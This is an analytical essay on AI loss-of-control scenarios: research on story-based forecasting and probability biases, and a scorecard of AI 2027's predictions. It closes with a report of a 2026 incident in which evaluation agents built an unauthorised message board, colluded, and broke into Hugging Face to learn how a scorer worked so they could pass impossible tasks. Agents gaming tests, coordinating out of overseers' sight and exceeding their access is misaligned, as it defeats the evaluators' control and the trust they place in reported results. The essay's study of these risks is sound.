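The study by Kieslich and colleagues had no comparison group, so it can't show that writing a story produced ideas that an ordinary questionnaire would have missed. But they compared the stories with earlier lists of AI's impacts, compiled by experts or from published research. The stories added the economic pressures and moral dilemmas of people who work in the news. In one, a journalist has to choose between an unreliable AI tool and doing his own research, which would take longer. His dilemma shows why someone might use a tool despite knowing that it makes mistakes,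 which a list entry such as "inaccurate news" doesn't explain.

The characters in the stories also caused harm for different reasons. Some did it on purpose, some failed to think ahead, and some took a risk because they feared losing their jobs. Each reason calls for a different remedy. Training might help a careless editor, but it would do little for one who understands the danger and is under pressure to publish no later than a competitor.

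This is probably the participants' most useful contribution, but it may be less novel than the comparison suggests. The earlier lists covered language models or image generators in general, so stories about newsrooms would naturally contain more detail about newsrooms. The participants were also not all laypeople, since many had professional knowledge of journalism or technology. A fairer comparison would have used experts' lists of harms to the news in particular.

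The participants also missed the environmental harm of generative AI, which was already on experts' lists but appeared in none of the 119 stories. The instructions directed participants towards the news, which may explain the omission. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that stories should complement expert assessments.

A harm that appears on no earlier list may still never happen. The stories were set five years after the summer of 2023, so in 2028 someone could check which of the developments they describe had occurred. That would test how well people foresee harm to the news rather than loss of control over AI. A few technology developers mentioned losing control over AI, but the task gave participants little reason to think about it.

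### Using model-written stories to judge a law

After writing their stories, participants considered a proposed European rule requiring clear labels on AI-generated content. In each group, participants predicted in 34% to 44% of their answers that the rule would be highly effective against the harms in their story, and in 15% to 29% that it would have no effect. Some participants expected readers to get used to the labels, as smokers do with warnings on cigarette packets. Others pointed out that people spreading fake news on purpose would ignore the rule.

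In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) tried to evaluate the final version of this rule with stories written by GPT-4. For each of the 50 types of harm that the earlier study had identified, GPT-4 wrote three stories set in the United States in 2029, then rewrote each one as if the rule were in force. Two of the researchers checked whether the stories depicted the intended harm. They kept 39 types, for a total of 117 pairs of stories.

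They then recruited 234 people in the United States to rate three pairs each on scales from 1 to 5. Six people rated each pair, and half of them started with the version in which the rule applied. The average severity rating was 3.66 without the rule and 0.38 lower with it. Raters also thought the harm would affect somewhat fewer people with the rule. The average plausibility rating was 3.94 without the rule and only 0.03 lower with it.

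One of the largest changes concerned a reader called Mary, who felt trapped among partisan news stories. When the stories were labelled as written by AI, she questioned them and looked for human writers with other views. The average severity fell by two points, from 4.67. Barnett and colleagues classify this harm as "loss of control", but they mean that Mary loses control over her own opinions, not that people lose control over an AI system.

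GPT-4 had already written the outcome, so the raters did not decide whether the law would work. In the first story of another pair, an AI-written scandal forces a political candidate out of a race. In the second, where the law applies, the article carries a label and readers all pay attention to a human fact-check. Some people in the earlier study had doubted that readers would do this. A lower severity score therefore shows that raters found the second story less harmful, but it is little evidence of what labels would do.

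The plausibility scores don't help either. Raters found the stories with the law about as plausible as those without it, but they might have found a third version, in which everybody ignored the labels, just as plausible. The researchers could have asked GPT-4 for several versions in which the law succeeded or failed for different reasons. Policymakers could then have looked for evidence about the assumption that determined the outcome, in this case whether readers notice labels.

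GPT-4 also depended heavily on the list of harms from the human stories. When the researchers gave it only the theme of well-being, nine of its ten stories involved mental harm and none physical harm. Even with specific instructions, it did not produce enough usable stories about "machine autonomy", which is probably the closest of the 50 types to loss of control over AI. Newer models may do better, but organisers who use a model to write scenarios should still check whether it repeats the same few ideas.

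### Imagining that a plan has already failed

Like some of RAND's groups, business teams sometimes work backwards from a failure, in an exercise called a premortem. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, an article for managers, the psychologist Gary Klein explains that the team assumes its project has already failed and asks what went wrong, whereas people reviewing a plan usually ask what might go wrong. This may make criticism easier, because a colleague who names a weakness is doing what the exercise requires and needn't seem disloyal.

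Klein based the method on "prospective hindsight", which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. He cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, *Back to the Future*, as showing that this makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their experiment can't show that people got better at identifying correct ones. Someone who gives thirteen reasons for a failed product launch instead of ten may have added three bad ones.

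Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010. As Collins describes the experiment, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its advantages and disadvantages, or only its disadvantages.

Lowering people's confidence is useful only if they were overconfident. The students might have been right to doubt the plan, or the premortem might make people doubt good plans as much as bad ones. Researchers could test this by giving participants real plans, some that succeeded and some that failed, with the names changed. A useful premortem would lower confidence more in the plans that failed. More evidence from people other than Klein, who developed the method, would also help. Later tests include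 an unpublished master's thesis by M. Peabody (2017) and a conference poster, *Premortem* (2020), but these are weak evidence that the result replicates.

Practitioners are more enthusiastic about premortems. An article from the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, describes a team that reviewed about two dozen military concepts between 2002 and 2007 and learned something new from a premortem every time. The team may have found real weaknesses, but it might also have learned something new by criticizing the concepts without a premortem.

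A group studying loss of control could begin a premortem by assuming that, in 2034, an electricity company can no longer manage without its AI system. Participants could then explain how this happened without first agreeing that it was likely. Their explanations might suggest things to investigate, but they couldn't show how likely the outcome was, because the organisers had assumed it. Other experiments have also found that imagining an event can make it seem more probable.

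### Predicting decisions by acting them out

The strongest evidence about accuracy comes from experiments on role-play, because the researchers knew what had happened. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), the forecasting researcher Kesten Green gave people disguised descriptions of six real conflicts, including a pay dispute between nurses and their employer, and asked them to predict the parties' decisions from a short list of options. People who relied on their own judgement were right 28% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, were right 37% of the time. When groups acted out the conflict as the opposing sides, 64% of their decisions matched the real ones.

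In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether people could get the same benefit without acting anything out. They asked people to think carefully about how each side would see a conflict before predicting what that side would decide. About a third of these predictions were correct, little better than guessing, while groups that acted out the same conflicts were right about 60% of the time.

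This second result suggests that someone writing a scenario alone can think carefully about what the president wants and what the company wants, and still fail to predict how they will respond to each other. If the same is true of decisions about AI, a group unsure how a government would respond to an AI company should have different people play the government and the company, even if one person then writes the story.

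These experiments don't show that role-play can reliably predict the future of AI. Green and Armstrong tested it on only a handful of conflicts, and they did much of the research themselves. They also chose which parties mattered and listed the possible decisions for the role-players. A group discussing loss of control has to do both itself, perhaps for a crisis ten years away, and may leave out an important party, such as a company that doesn't exist yet.

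Green's work gives some reason to take the Intelligence Rising players' unwillingness to delay deployment seriously as evidence of how people behave when they compete, even if the rules also played a part. But experiments on human disputes can't give us reason to trust the game's rulings on whether an AI was safe.

### How researchers could test loss-of-control scenarios

The healthcare result is the most likely to carry over to loss of control, because a story could prompt people to look beyond the first few dangers that occur to them. But a story might also narrow their attention. Participants who read about an AI system copying itself onto other computers might think of many ways for it to escape but forget to ask whether a hospital could still work without the system. Experts who already know the usual plots might gain less from a story than the people in the healthcare study did.

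Researchers can't check predictions of loss of control against a long record of real cases, as Green did with conflicts, but they could create a partial answer key by inventing an AI company and hiding ten faults in its procedures. For instance, the stop button might depend on the same network as the AI, or warnings might go to an employee who left last year. Several groups would receive the same documents and amount of time. Some would write scenarios, some would hold a premortem, some would diagram who controls what, and others would just list possible problems. Reviewers who didn't know which method a group had used would count the hidden faults it found and judge whether its other concerns were realistic.

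Planting ten known faults for reviewers to find would test whether stories help people find hazards that the researchers already understand. It couldn't test whether stories reveal dangers that nobody has thought of, though reviewers might find a real fault that the researchers had left in by accident. A long list wouldn't count as a success in itself. A group that found eight of the ten faults and raised three false alarms would have done better than one that found four and raised thirty, even though the second group had named about three times as many problems.

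## Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

A group that finds a real fault, such as a stop button on the same network as the AI, still has to judge how likely the fault is to lead to disaster. Writing a story about the disaster can distort that judgement. Each event the writer adds makes the exact story less likely, but may also make it easier to picture and so more convincing.

### Multiplying the steps

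The conjunction rule, a basic law of probability, states that two events together can't be more likely than either of them alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

An AI system can't be more likely to escape from a company and hide abroad than to escape at all, because it escapes in every future where it does both.

The probability that every step in a story happens is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that all the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones. The probability that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7%, and an eleventh such step lowers it to about 8.6%. A critic who checks the steps one at a time may still accept all ten, because each is likely.

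The same arithmetic makes any detailed account improbable, including a true one. Someone in 1985 who wrote an accurate monthly history of the next ten years would have described an extremely improbable course of events. A low probability for the exact story is therefore a weak objection to a forecast. The number of steps the ending depends on matters more. If the ending needs only four of the eleven, and the other seven don't affect those four, the relevant probability is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The ending of *AI 2027* probably doesn't depend on Vice President Vance's election victory, so removing that detail would make the scenario more probable and leave humanity's fate much the same.

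### A test on professional forecasters

People often judge an outcome more likely when it includes extra detail. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), partly with 115 people attending a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations.

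The invasion and a suspension of relations together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because the countries could suspend relations for some other reason. But the geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the effect of a few very high answers, was 0.47% with the invasion and 0.14% without it. The forecasters made the same mistake, to a lesser degree, about a 30% fall in American oil consumption. They gave it 0.22% by itself and 0.36% when the question also included a dramatic rise in oil prices.

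Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so nobody contradicted themselves directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that this also rules out the misunderstanding that can occur when someone sees both versions and takes the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion.

The added detail had the most effect when it supplied a cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age described a different man, only 29% made the same kind of error. Adding a motive had a similar effect. Students ranked what the police might discover about a secretive businessman, and on average they thought it more likely that he had killed an employee to stop him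 talking to the police than that he had killed an employee. A story in which an AI sabotages safety research because it fears replacement may likewise seem more probable than one in which it sabotages the research for any reason.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when people estimate how likely a cause and its effect are to both happen, they think about how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. That probability is usually high, so it raises their estimate. A reader may correctly judge that a company would release an unsafe model if a rival had just stolen its lead, but forget to consider how likely that was.

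Another reading of the Istanbul result is that the question reminded one group of forecasters of a danger the other group had overlooked, since Poland was under martial law in 1982. If so, 0.14% was too low, and 0.47% may have been nearer to a careful forecaster's estimate. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was further from the truth. A story about losing control of AI could similarly raise an estimate that had been too low.

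Some psychologists think the way researchers ask the question causes many of these errors. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* describes Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many of them disappear when people think about frequencies, such as how many men out of 100, instead of the probability of a single case. Collins sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach but much less with his wish to overturn the original findings. If Gigerenzer is right, readers of a scenario may judge it better by counting how many of 100 imagined futures still match the story after each step. They would still have to guess the numbers, since nobody can survey real futures.

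### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

The simulation heuristic is the tendency to judge events as more likely when they are easier to imagine. Unlike the conjunction error, it can affect a single event with no extra detail. According to Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), merely mentioning an outcome makes people think it more likely, and the effect is especially strong if they first have to imagine or explain it. They cite, for example, an experiment in which people imagined Gerald Ford winning a presidential election. In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Edward Hirt and Keith Markman report that studies had consistently found the effect when comparing people who imagined an outcome with people who did not.

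The psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a reason in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of such experiments. To explain how something could happen, people temporarily assume that it is true and then see how well it fits what they know. This assumption changes what information they look for and how they weigh it, at the expense of the alternatives.

Suppose a writer assumes that an electricity company can no longer manage without its AI system. She notices that experienced operators are retiring, because this fits the story, and looks for similar signs. She has no reason to look up what household batteries do when they stop receiving instructions, although the answer might show that the company could cope without the AI. By the end she has learned several true facts, but nearly all of them support her assumption.

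According to Koehler, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true raises their confidence in it. This would include reading a scenario, acting one out, or holding a premortem. If the effect grows with the time people spend on a story, writers would be at greater risk than readers, since some writers spend months on one. AI Futures Project acknowledges in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that describing a future in painstaking detail may lead writers to overestimate its likelihood, and attributes this to the simulation heuristic.

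### Tetlock's experts and the break-up of Canada

An obvious remedy is to imagine several different futures. Consultants sell scenario exercises to businesses partly by promising that considering more possibilities will make managers less overconfident. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent about 20 years measuring the accuracy of political experts' forecasts, tried such exercises on his experts. He asked them to imagine various ways Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy.

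The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open*, first published on Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts found each future more believable as they thought about it, but they didn't lower their estimates for the others to compensate.

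Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100% and lower a 40% estimate to about 25%. The estimates would then be consistent but not necessarily accurate, because the more vivid futures had probably been inflated more than the dull ones. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, LeCompte reports that the inflation was greater for futures involving change than for those in which things stayed the same; more detail also increased it.

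The effect was larger for specialists than for well-informed outsiders. It was also larger for "foxes", Tetlock's name for self-critical experts who draw on many ideas, than for "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything. Foxes usually made better forecasts than hedgehogs, but their openness made them easier to persuade with a story. When Tetlock's experts learned that their totals were impossible, hedgehogs tended to return to their estimates from before the exercise, while foxes tended to keep the proportions they had reached by imagining the scenarios.

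However, the hedgehogs may have resisted stories without being able to tell good ones from bad. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2017) found that experts strongly committed to a theory were more likely to reject suggestions that history had nearly gone another way. Such an expert might dismiss even a good scenario about AI because of that commitment.

The exercises also seemed to make forecasts less accurate, because experts raised their estimates for events that did not happen. LeCompte describes this evidence as limited, and it is weaker than the evidence from impossible totals, such as 158%, which are wrong whatever happens to Canada. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely would have looked harmful. If Tetlock had asked about a country that was about to collapse, the same exercise might have improved the forecasts.

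### Yudkowsky's case against fictional evidence

In an essay from 2007, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky objects to discussions of AI that start from films such as *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Few people in these discussions believe that the films are true. He thinks the films mislead them anyway, and his argument has roughly four premises:

1. Storytellers choose events that make a good story, which are often not the likeliest ones. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who noticed that films hardly ever show humanity dying out suddenly and without warning.
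2. A story can't express uncertainty. A forecaster can give one possibility 30% and another 20%, but a hero can't walk into an alien spaceship carrying 30% of a sword and 20% of a crowbar.
3. Something is evidence for a claim only if people would be less likely to observe it were the claim false. A studio could have made *The Terminator* whether or not real AI would turn out to be hostile.
4. People still start from the film when they think about AI, and they neglect the many possibilities that no film has shown.

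Someone who uses a film to judge what AI will probably do is therefore treating an invented case as if it had been observed.

The argument works well against using the vignette about the electricity company as a forecast. Suppose a speaker tells the story to a parliamentary committee and concludes that utilities will probably become unable to manage without AI. The writer chose to make the batteries depend on the AI, and another writer with the same information could have chosen otherwise, so the committee can't tell from the story how many utilities are like the one it describes.

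Now suppose a witness tells the committee that an AI that obeyed every instruction could never leave people dependent on it. The same vignette is a good reply, because a single possible case refutes a claim that something can't happen. It doesn't matter that the writer picked this case because it was dramatic, or that the story leaves out other possible outcomes. But every step in the story has to be possible, and engineers would have to confirm that.

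The witness may then explain that "no way" only meant "very unlikely". The vignette doesn't refute this weaker claim, which is about how often such things would happen. But an audience that has just seen the vignette refute the first claim could easily think it had refuted both.

Yudkowsky's argument is weaker against a scenario forecast than against a film. The *AI 2027* team was trying to predict the future, and it changed the draft when the news contradicted it, as with the Californian safety bill. The team would presumably have written a different scenario if the evidence had pointed elsewhere, so the scenario is some evidence about the future, though only as good as the team's judgement. The second premise still applies in full. AI Futures Project concedes that it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises its most advanced AI "with 38% probability", so the writers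 have to choose whether it happens.

### When each route is unlikely but the outcome is not

People who worry about losing control of AI needn't believe any particular story about how it would happen. Each added detail makes a story less likely, but showing that one route is improbable doesn't rule out the others, and the combined probability of all the routes may still be large.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities. One reason was the conjunction error. The other was that scenarios make an outcome produced by a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing.

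Suppose a company keeps control of its AI only if ten safeguards all work for the next decade, and each has a 97% chance of working given that the others do. The chance that all ten work is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 26%. A story about one particular safeguard failing would have a probability of only about 3%, and readers might reasonably find each of these stories far-fetched. In this case, the reassuring story is the one that requires many things to all happen, because every safeguard has to work.

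The calculation assumes that the company needs every safeguard. If any one of them would be enough, control fails only when all ten do. That is extremely unlikely if they fail independently, but much more likely if the same pressure to save time weakens them together. Two people who agree on how likely each safeguard is to fail can therefore disagree enormously about the danger, and to resolve this they would need to examine how the safeguards are connected.

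The same care is necessary when adding up different routes. Suppose a group has thought of five, to which it gives probabilities of 6%, 5%, 4%, 3% and 2%. All the figures are invented. If the routes are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can happen in the same future, the chance that one of them happens is simply the sum, 20%. This is more than three times the chance of the likeliest route. Other assumptions give different totals:

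| Assumption about the routes | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| The five are mutually exclusive and the list is complete | 20% |
| The five are independent, so more than one can happen | About 18.5% |
| The four smaller routes happen only in futures where the largest also happens | 6% |
| The five are mutually exclusive, and routes nobody listed add another 10% | 30% |
| The five are mutually exclusive, but imagining them inflated the estimates as much as it did for Canada | About 13% |

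For two routes, A and B, the general rule is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Subtracting the last term avoids counting futures that contain both routes twice. Stories about AI are likely to overlap often. In a single future, a model might deceive its trainers, be stolen by spies and make a secret deal with another model. A group can reduce the overlap by sorting futures by how control is first lost, so that each future falls into exactly one category.

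An incomplete list has the opposite effect. It understates the total, because any missing route adds to it unless that route overlaps entirely with the others. But this doesn't justify adding whatever number seems right for the unknown routes. People could also keep control in countless ways, including some that nobody has thought of, and the estimates for all outcomes, good and bad, must add up to 100%.

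### The argument over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* brought these issues to a large audience. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Jasmine Sun asked Daniel Kokotajlo whether the scenario created an illusion of certainty. She said the earlier predictions might each sound reasonable, but their probabilities multiply until the whole story is very unlikely, and people may end up working on the wrong problems. She also mentioned titotal, a LessWrong user who blamed errors in the team's forecasting model for a dangerous illusion of certainty. Other critics she mentioned thought the scenario made doom seem inevitable and hid how much people could still do.

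Kokotajlo replies that he expects only a broad resemblance. This is a good answer to the objection that multiplying the probabilities of each step makes the whole story unlikely, because even an accurate history of the future written in 1985 would have been improbable. But his claim is vaguer than the story itself. A "broad resemblance" might mean that AI takes over AI research, or that it goes on to take over the government, and these have different probabilities. A reader would need a list of the features that count to judge how likely the resemblance is.

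His other answer was that people should write more scenarios, because readers who can see a tree of possible futures won't mistake one branch for a certainty. The team was working on two more branches at the time of the interview. The two existing endings help answer the complaint about inevitability, but they do less to reduce readers' certainty about earlier events. Both follow from the same 2027, in which OpenBrain has already built Agent-4, so a reader who doubts that such an AI will exist so soon has no branch in which it arrives later.

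Tetlock's results are a problem for this answer, because his experts considered several futures and judged all of them too likely. A larger tree may stop readers from fixing on one story but make every branch seem more likely than it is. The tree would work better if the writers gave each branch a probability, including a branch for everything they had left out, and made the probabilities add up to 100%.

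The supplementary forecasts are more promising because they can express uncertainty outside the story. *AI 2027* came with separate research on when certain kinds of AI would arrive, how quickly they would improve, how much computing power companies would have, how well companies would protect their systems, and what goals those systems would develop. In notes to the scenario, AI Futures Project explained that its predictions up to 2026 rested largely on extending existing trends, and that it was substantially less certain about what came after. It thought the progress described in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times more slowly or more quickly, so that year's events might take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

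These forecasts let critics dispute specific numbers rather than the plot, as titotal did. Some support the story more than others. Kokotajlo has said that the team worked on the scenario and the research in parallel. The computing forecasts went directly into the scenario, while the model of when advanced AI would arrive served mostly as a check on a date the team had already chosen using his own judgement and a cruder version of the model. He said the team would have rewritten the story if the later results had made 2027 implausible. Even five excellent forecasts wouldn't give the probability of the ending, which also depends on events such as the committee's vote to keep using Agent-4.

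The dispute about the date turned partly on the difference between a most likely year and a median. The most likely year, or mode, is the single year with the highest probability. The median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives advanced AI these chances of arriving:

| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of having arrived by the end of it |
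|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 16% | 21% |
| 2028 | 14% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | – |

The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and the forecaster thinks there is a 79% chance that the AI won't have arrived by the end of 2027. A story set in the most likely year can therefore be a best guess about the date and still probably be wrong.

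The team's own numbers were closer together than those in this invented example. Kokotajlo has said that his median was 2027 until further work moved it to 2028 before publication, which the team mentioned in a footnote. The team considered moving the story back a year but decided that this would take a lot of time and hardly change the implications. In November 2025 it added a notice to the main page to explain that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later.

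This shows that the team didn't claim advanced AI would certainly arrive in 2027. It doesn't fully answer the complaint about the format, because readers remember a year in a title much more easily than a footnote about medians. Kokotajlo thinks most readers understood that the scenario was only a best guess. Researchers could check by comparing the estimates of people who read the story with those of people who read only the supplementary forecasts.

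As a simpler check, writers can record how likely they think people are to lose control of AI by certain dates, once before starting the story and again after finishing it. A higher second estimate may be justified if they found a route to losing control that they had missed, or learned that a safeguard they had assumed doesn't exist. If they can't point to such a discovery, the increase probably comes from familiarity with the story.

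## How published scenarios compare with later events

Once the dates in a scenario have passed, readers can check it against what happened. They can easily do this badly, because someone who already knows the outcome will notice the passages that match and skim the others.

### How to score a scenario fairly

A scorer should list all the scenario's claims before looking up any outcomes, then report a result for each one. Otherwise the scorer may be tempted to excuse a failed prediction by saying the writer only included it for colour, and leave it out. The list also shows which claims are too vague to score. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says vague statements are more likely to be true, but thinks specific ones can be worth making even when they are unlikely. A specific claim that comes true therefore deserves more credit than a vague one.

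Trends and events need separate scores. If a scenario has spending on AI doubling by June and it doubles by October, the writer was nearly right. But a predicted treaty between two governments gets no partial credit if they never sign it.

The scorer should also compare the scenario with a simple extrapolation of recent trends. If the extrapolation would have made the same predictions, the scenario's success is little evidence of the writer's insight.

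Some predictions will not have reached their deadlines when they are checked. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a set of AI forecasts from 2024, marks the arrival of artificial general intelligence by 2027 as "open". It also does not count the AI revenue forecast as a success, despite favourable headlines, because actual revenue was well behind it.

### The record of *What 2026 Looks Like*

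*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside check of Kokotajlo's 2021 story, rated 35 of its claims about 2022 to 2024 for correctness and difficulty. The difficulty scale ran from 1, for things people already knew, to 5, for things no trend pointed to. The last column below adds up the yearly figures because the paper's printed totals contain a mistake.

| Rating | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 | All three years |
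|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or unclear | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Number of claims | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

Just over half the claims were right, though the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. These ratings are useful as a second opinion but rough, because the scorer spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after hearing from Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo.

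One of Kokotajlo's most impressive correct predictions was that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough to recover the cost of training their models within about a year. His estimate of the computing power that the largest training run would use by 2024 was also close. He wrongly predicted that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 and that new factories would ease the chip shortage. The scorer found seven new chip factories from those years, but none could make the most advanced chips.

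The scorer also praised the claim that nobody would build substantially bigger models in 2024. Collier disagrees in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), because companies did train some bigger models that year. The scorer could have settled this by deciding beforehand how much bigger counts as "substantially" bigger.

Collier went through the rest of the story with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had expected that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work for longer before answering, and that AI agents would browse the internet and run for long periods. Both happened, but he thought developers would get there by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, and they instead used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander lists two events that the story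 dated too late. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI first beat people at Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025.

The story's largest error was its political prediction that AI propaganda and censorship would drive people with different views onto separate internets. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, but that outsiders can't measure how much bots influence opinion.

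The scorer had the impression that the technical claims had been more accurate than those about society. If this is typical of scenarios, it matters for those about loss of control, because their plots depend on what companies and governments do as well as on what AI can do.

Some of the scenario's technical success came from extrapolation. Kokotajlo says he based his model sizes partly on trends in Ajeya Cotra's work. His prediction of the move from chatbots to agents is more impressive because no chart showed it, although he thinks he was lucky to get the years right. The scenario is also one story by one writer, and people chose to examine it partly because it had done well, so scoring every draft from the 2021 workshop would be a better test of the method.

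### How the writers of *AI 2027* graded themselves

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, compares the first months of their later scenario, AI 2027, with what happened. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario. Their overall estimate was about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months.

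The figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less informative than what AI could do, so they averaged within each category first and got between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They graded their own work, but reported both methods, preferred the less flattering one and published the spreadsheet.

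The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas a leading company in the story reached that value in June. The least accurate benchmark prediction was for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The writers expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%. Their prediction was off by 10.5 percentage points, while a prediction of no change would have been off by 2.5.

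Other forecasters were also too optimistic about this test, predicting 88% for the end of 2025 in a survey when the actual figure was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so it is unsurprising that the *AI 2027* team's forecast was too high.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, was more favourable to the scenario. It found that an AI system had passed the level predicted for August 2025 on a test of computer use, but not until 3 October.

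*AI 2027* scored worst on its prediction of how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives the scenario's plot. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers said this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting point in early 2025, rather than because it had found the speed-up growing much more slowly than predicted.

The team graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on the method, with 75% as a working figure (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). This doesn't show that progress had accelerated since February, because the team had removed some predictions from the list. These were the ones about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench Verified prediction, which had missed badly, and the ones about computing power in late 2025.

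The team also acknowledged some clear misses. Their biggest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, although they wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure it. In the story, China brings its AI companies together into one national effort in mid-2026, but the team saw no sign of this. They thought real AI companies were less secure than the fictional OpenBrain was by that point in the story.

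A single pace figure is a poor measure of such misses. The team checks whether events are roughly on track, estimates how fast they are moving, and then shifts the later dates. That works for revenue, which can reach a predicted level a few months late. But if China never combines its AI companies, the prediction was wrong, and moving the date will not correct it. The team could set a date for each such event after which they would count the prediction as failed.

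### Why the right pace doesn't confirm the ending

*AI 2027* has two endings, and people lose control of AI in only one of them. Both follow the same story until the autumn of 2027, so the predictions that had come true by 2026 don't favor either ending, and even a perfect record up to then wouldn't.

A good record counts against some other views. Anyone who expected AI progress to stop in 2025 was wrong, and the writers' judgement about technology deserves more trust than before. But the race ending also requires an AI with the wrong goals, researchers who can't read its thoughts, a committee that keeps using it and a government that hands over power. Revenue and coding scores help estimate when such an AI might exist, but they are hardly any evidence about those four conditions.

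Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the success of his 2021 scenario should make her believe *AI 2027*. He answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The newer scenario extends fewer years ahead, but he thinks it contains more technological change, including AI that improves itself, which should make it harder to get right.

One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noticed that the team could rigorously grade numbers such as benchmark scores, but could not grade claims about alignment until something went seriously wrong, which happened five months after the grading.

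### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards for this test, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

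In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents had set up and used an unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway.

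The two main investigations differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers.

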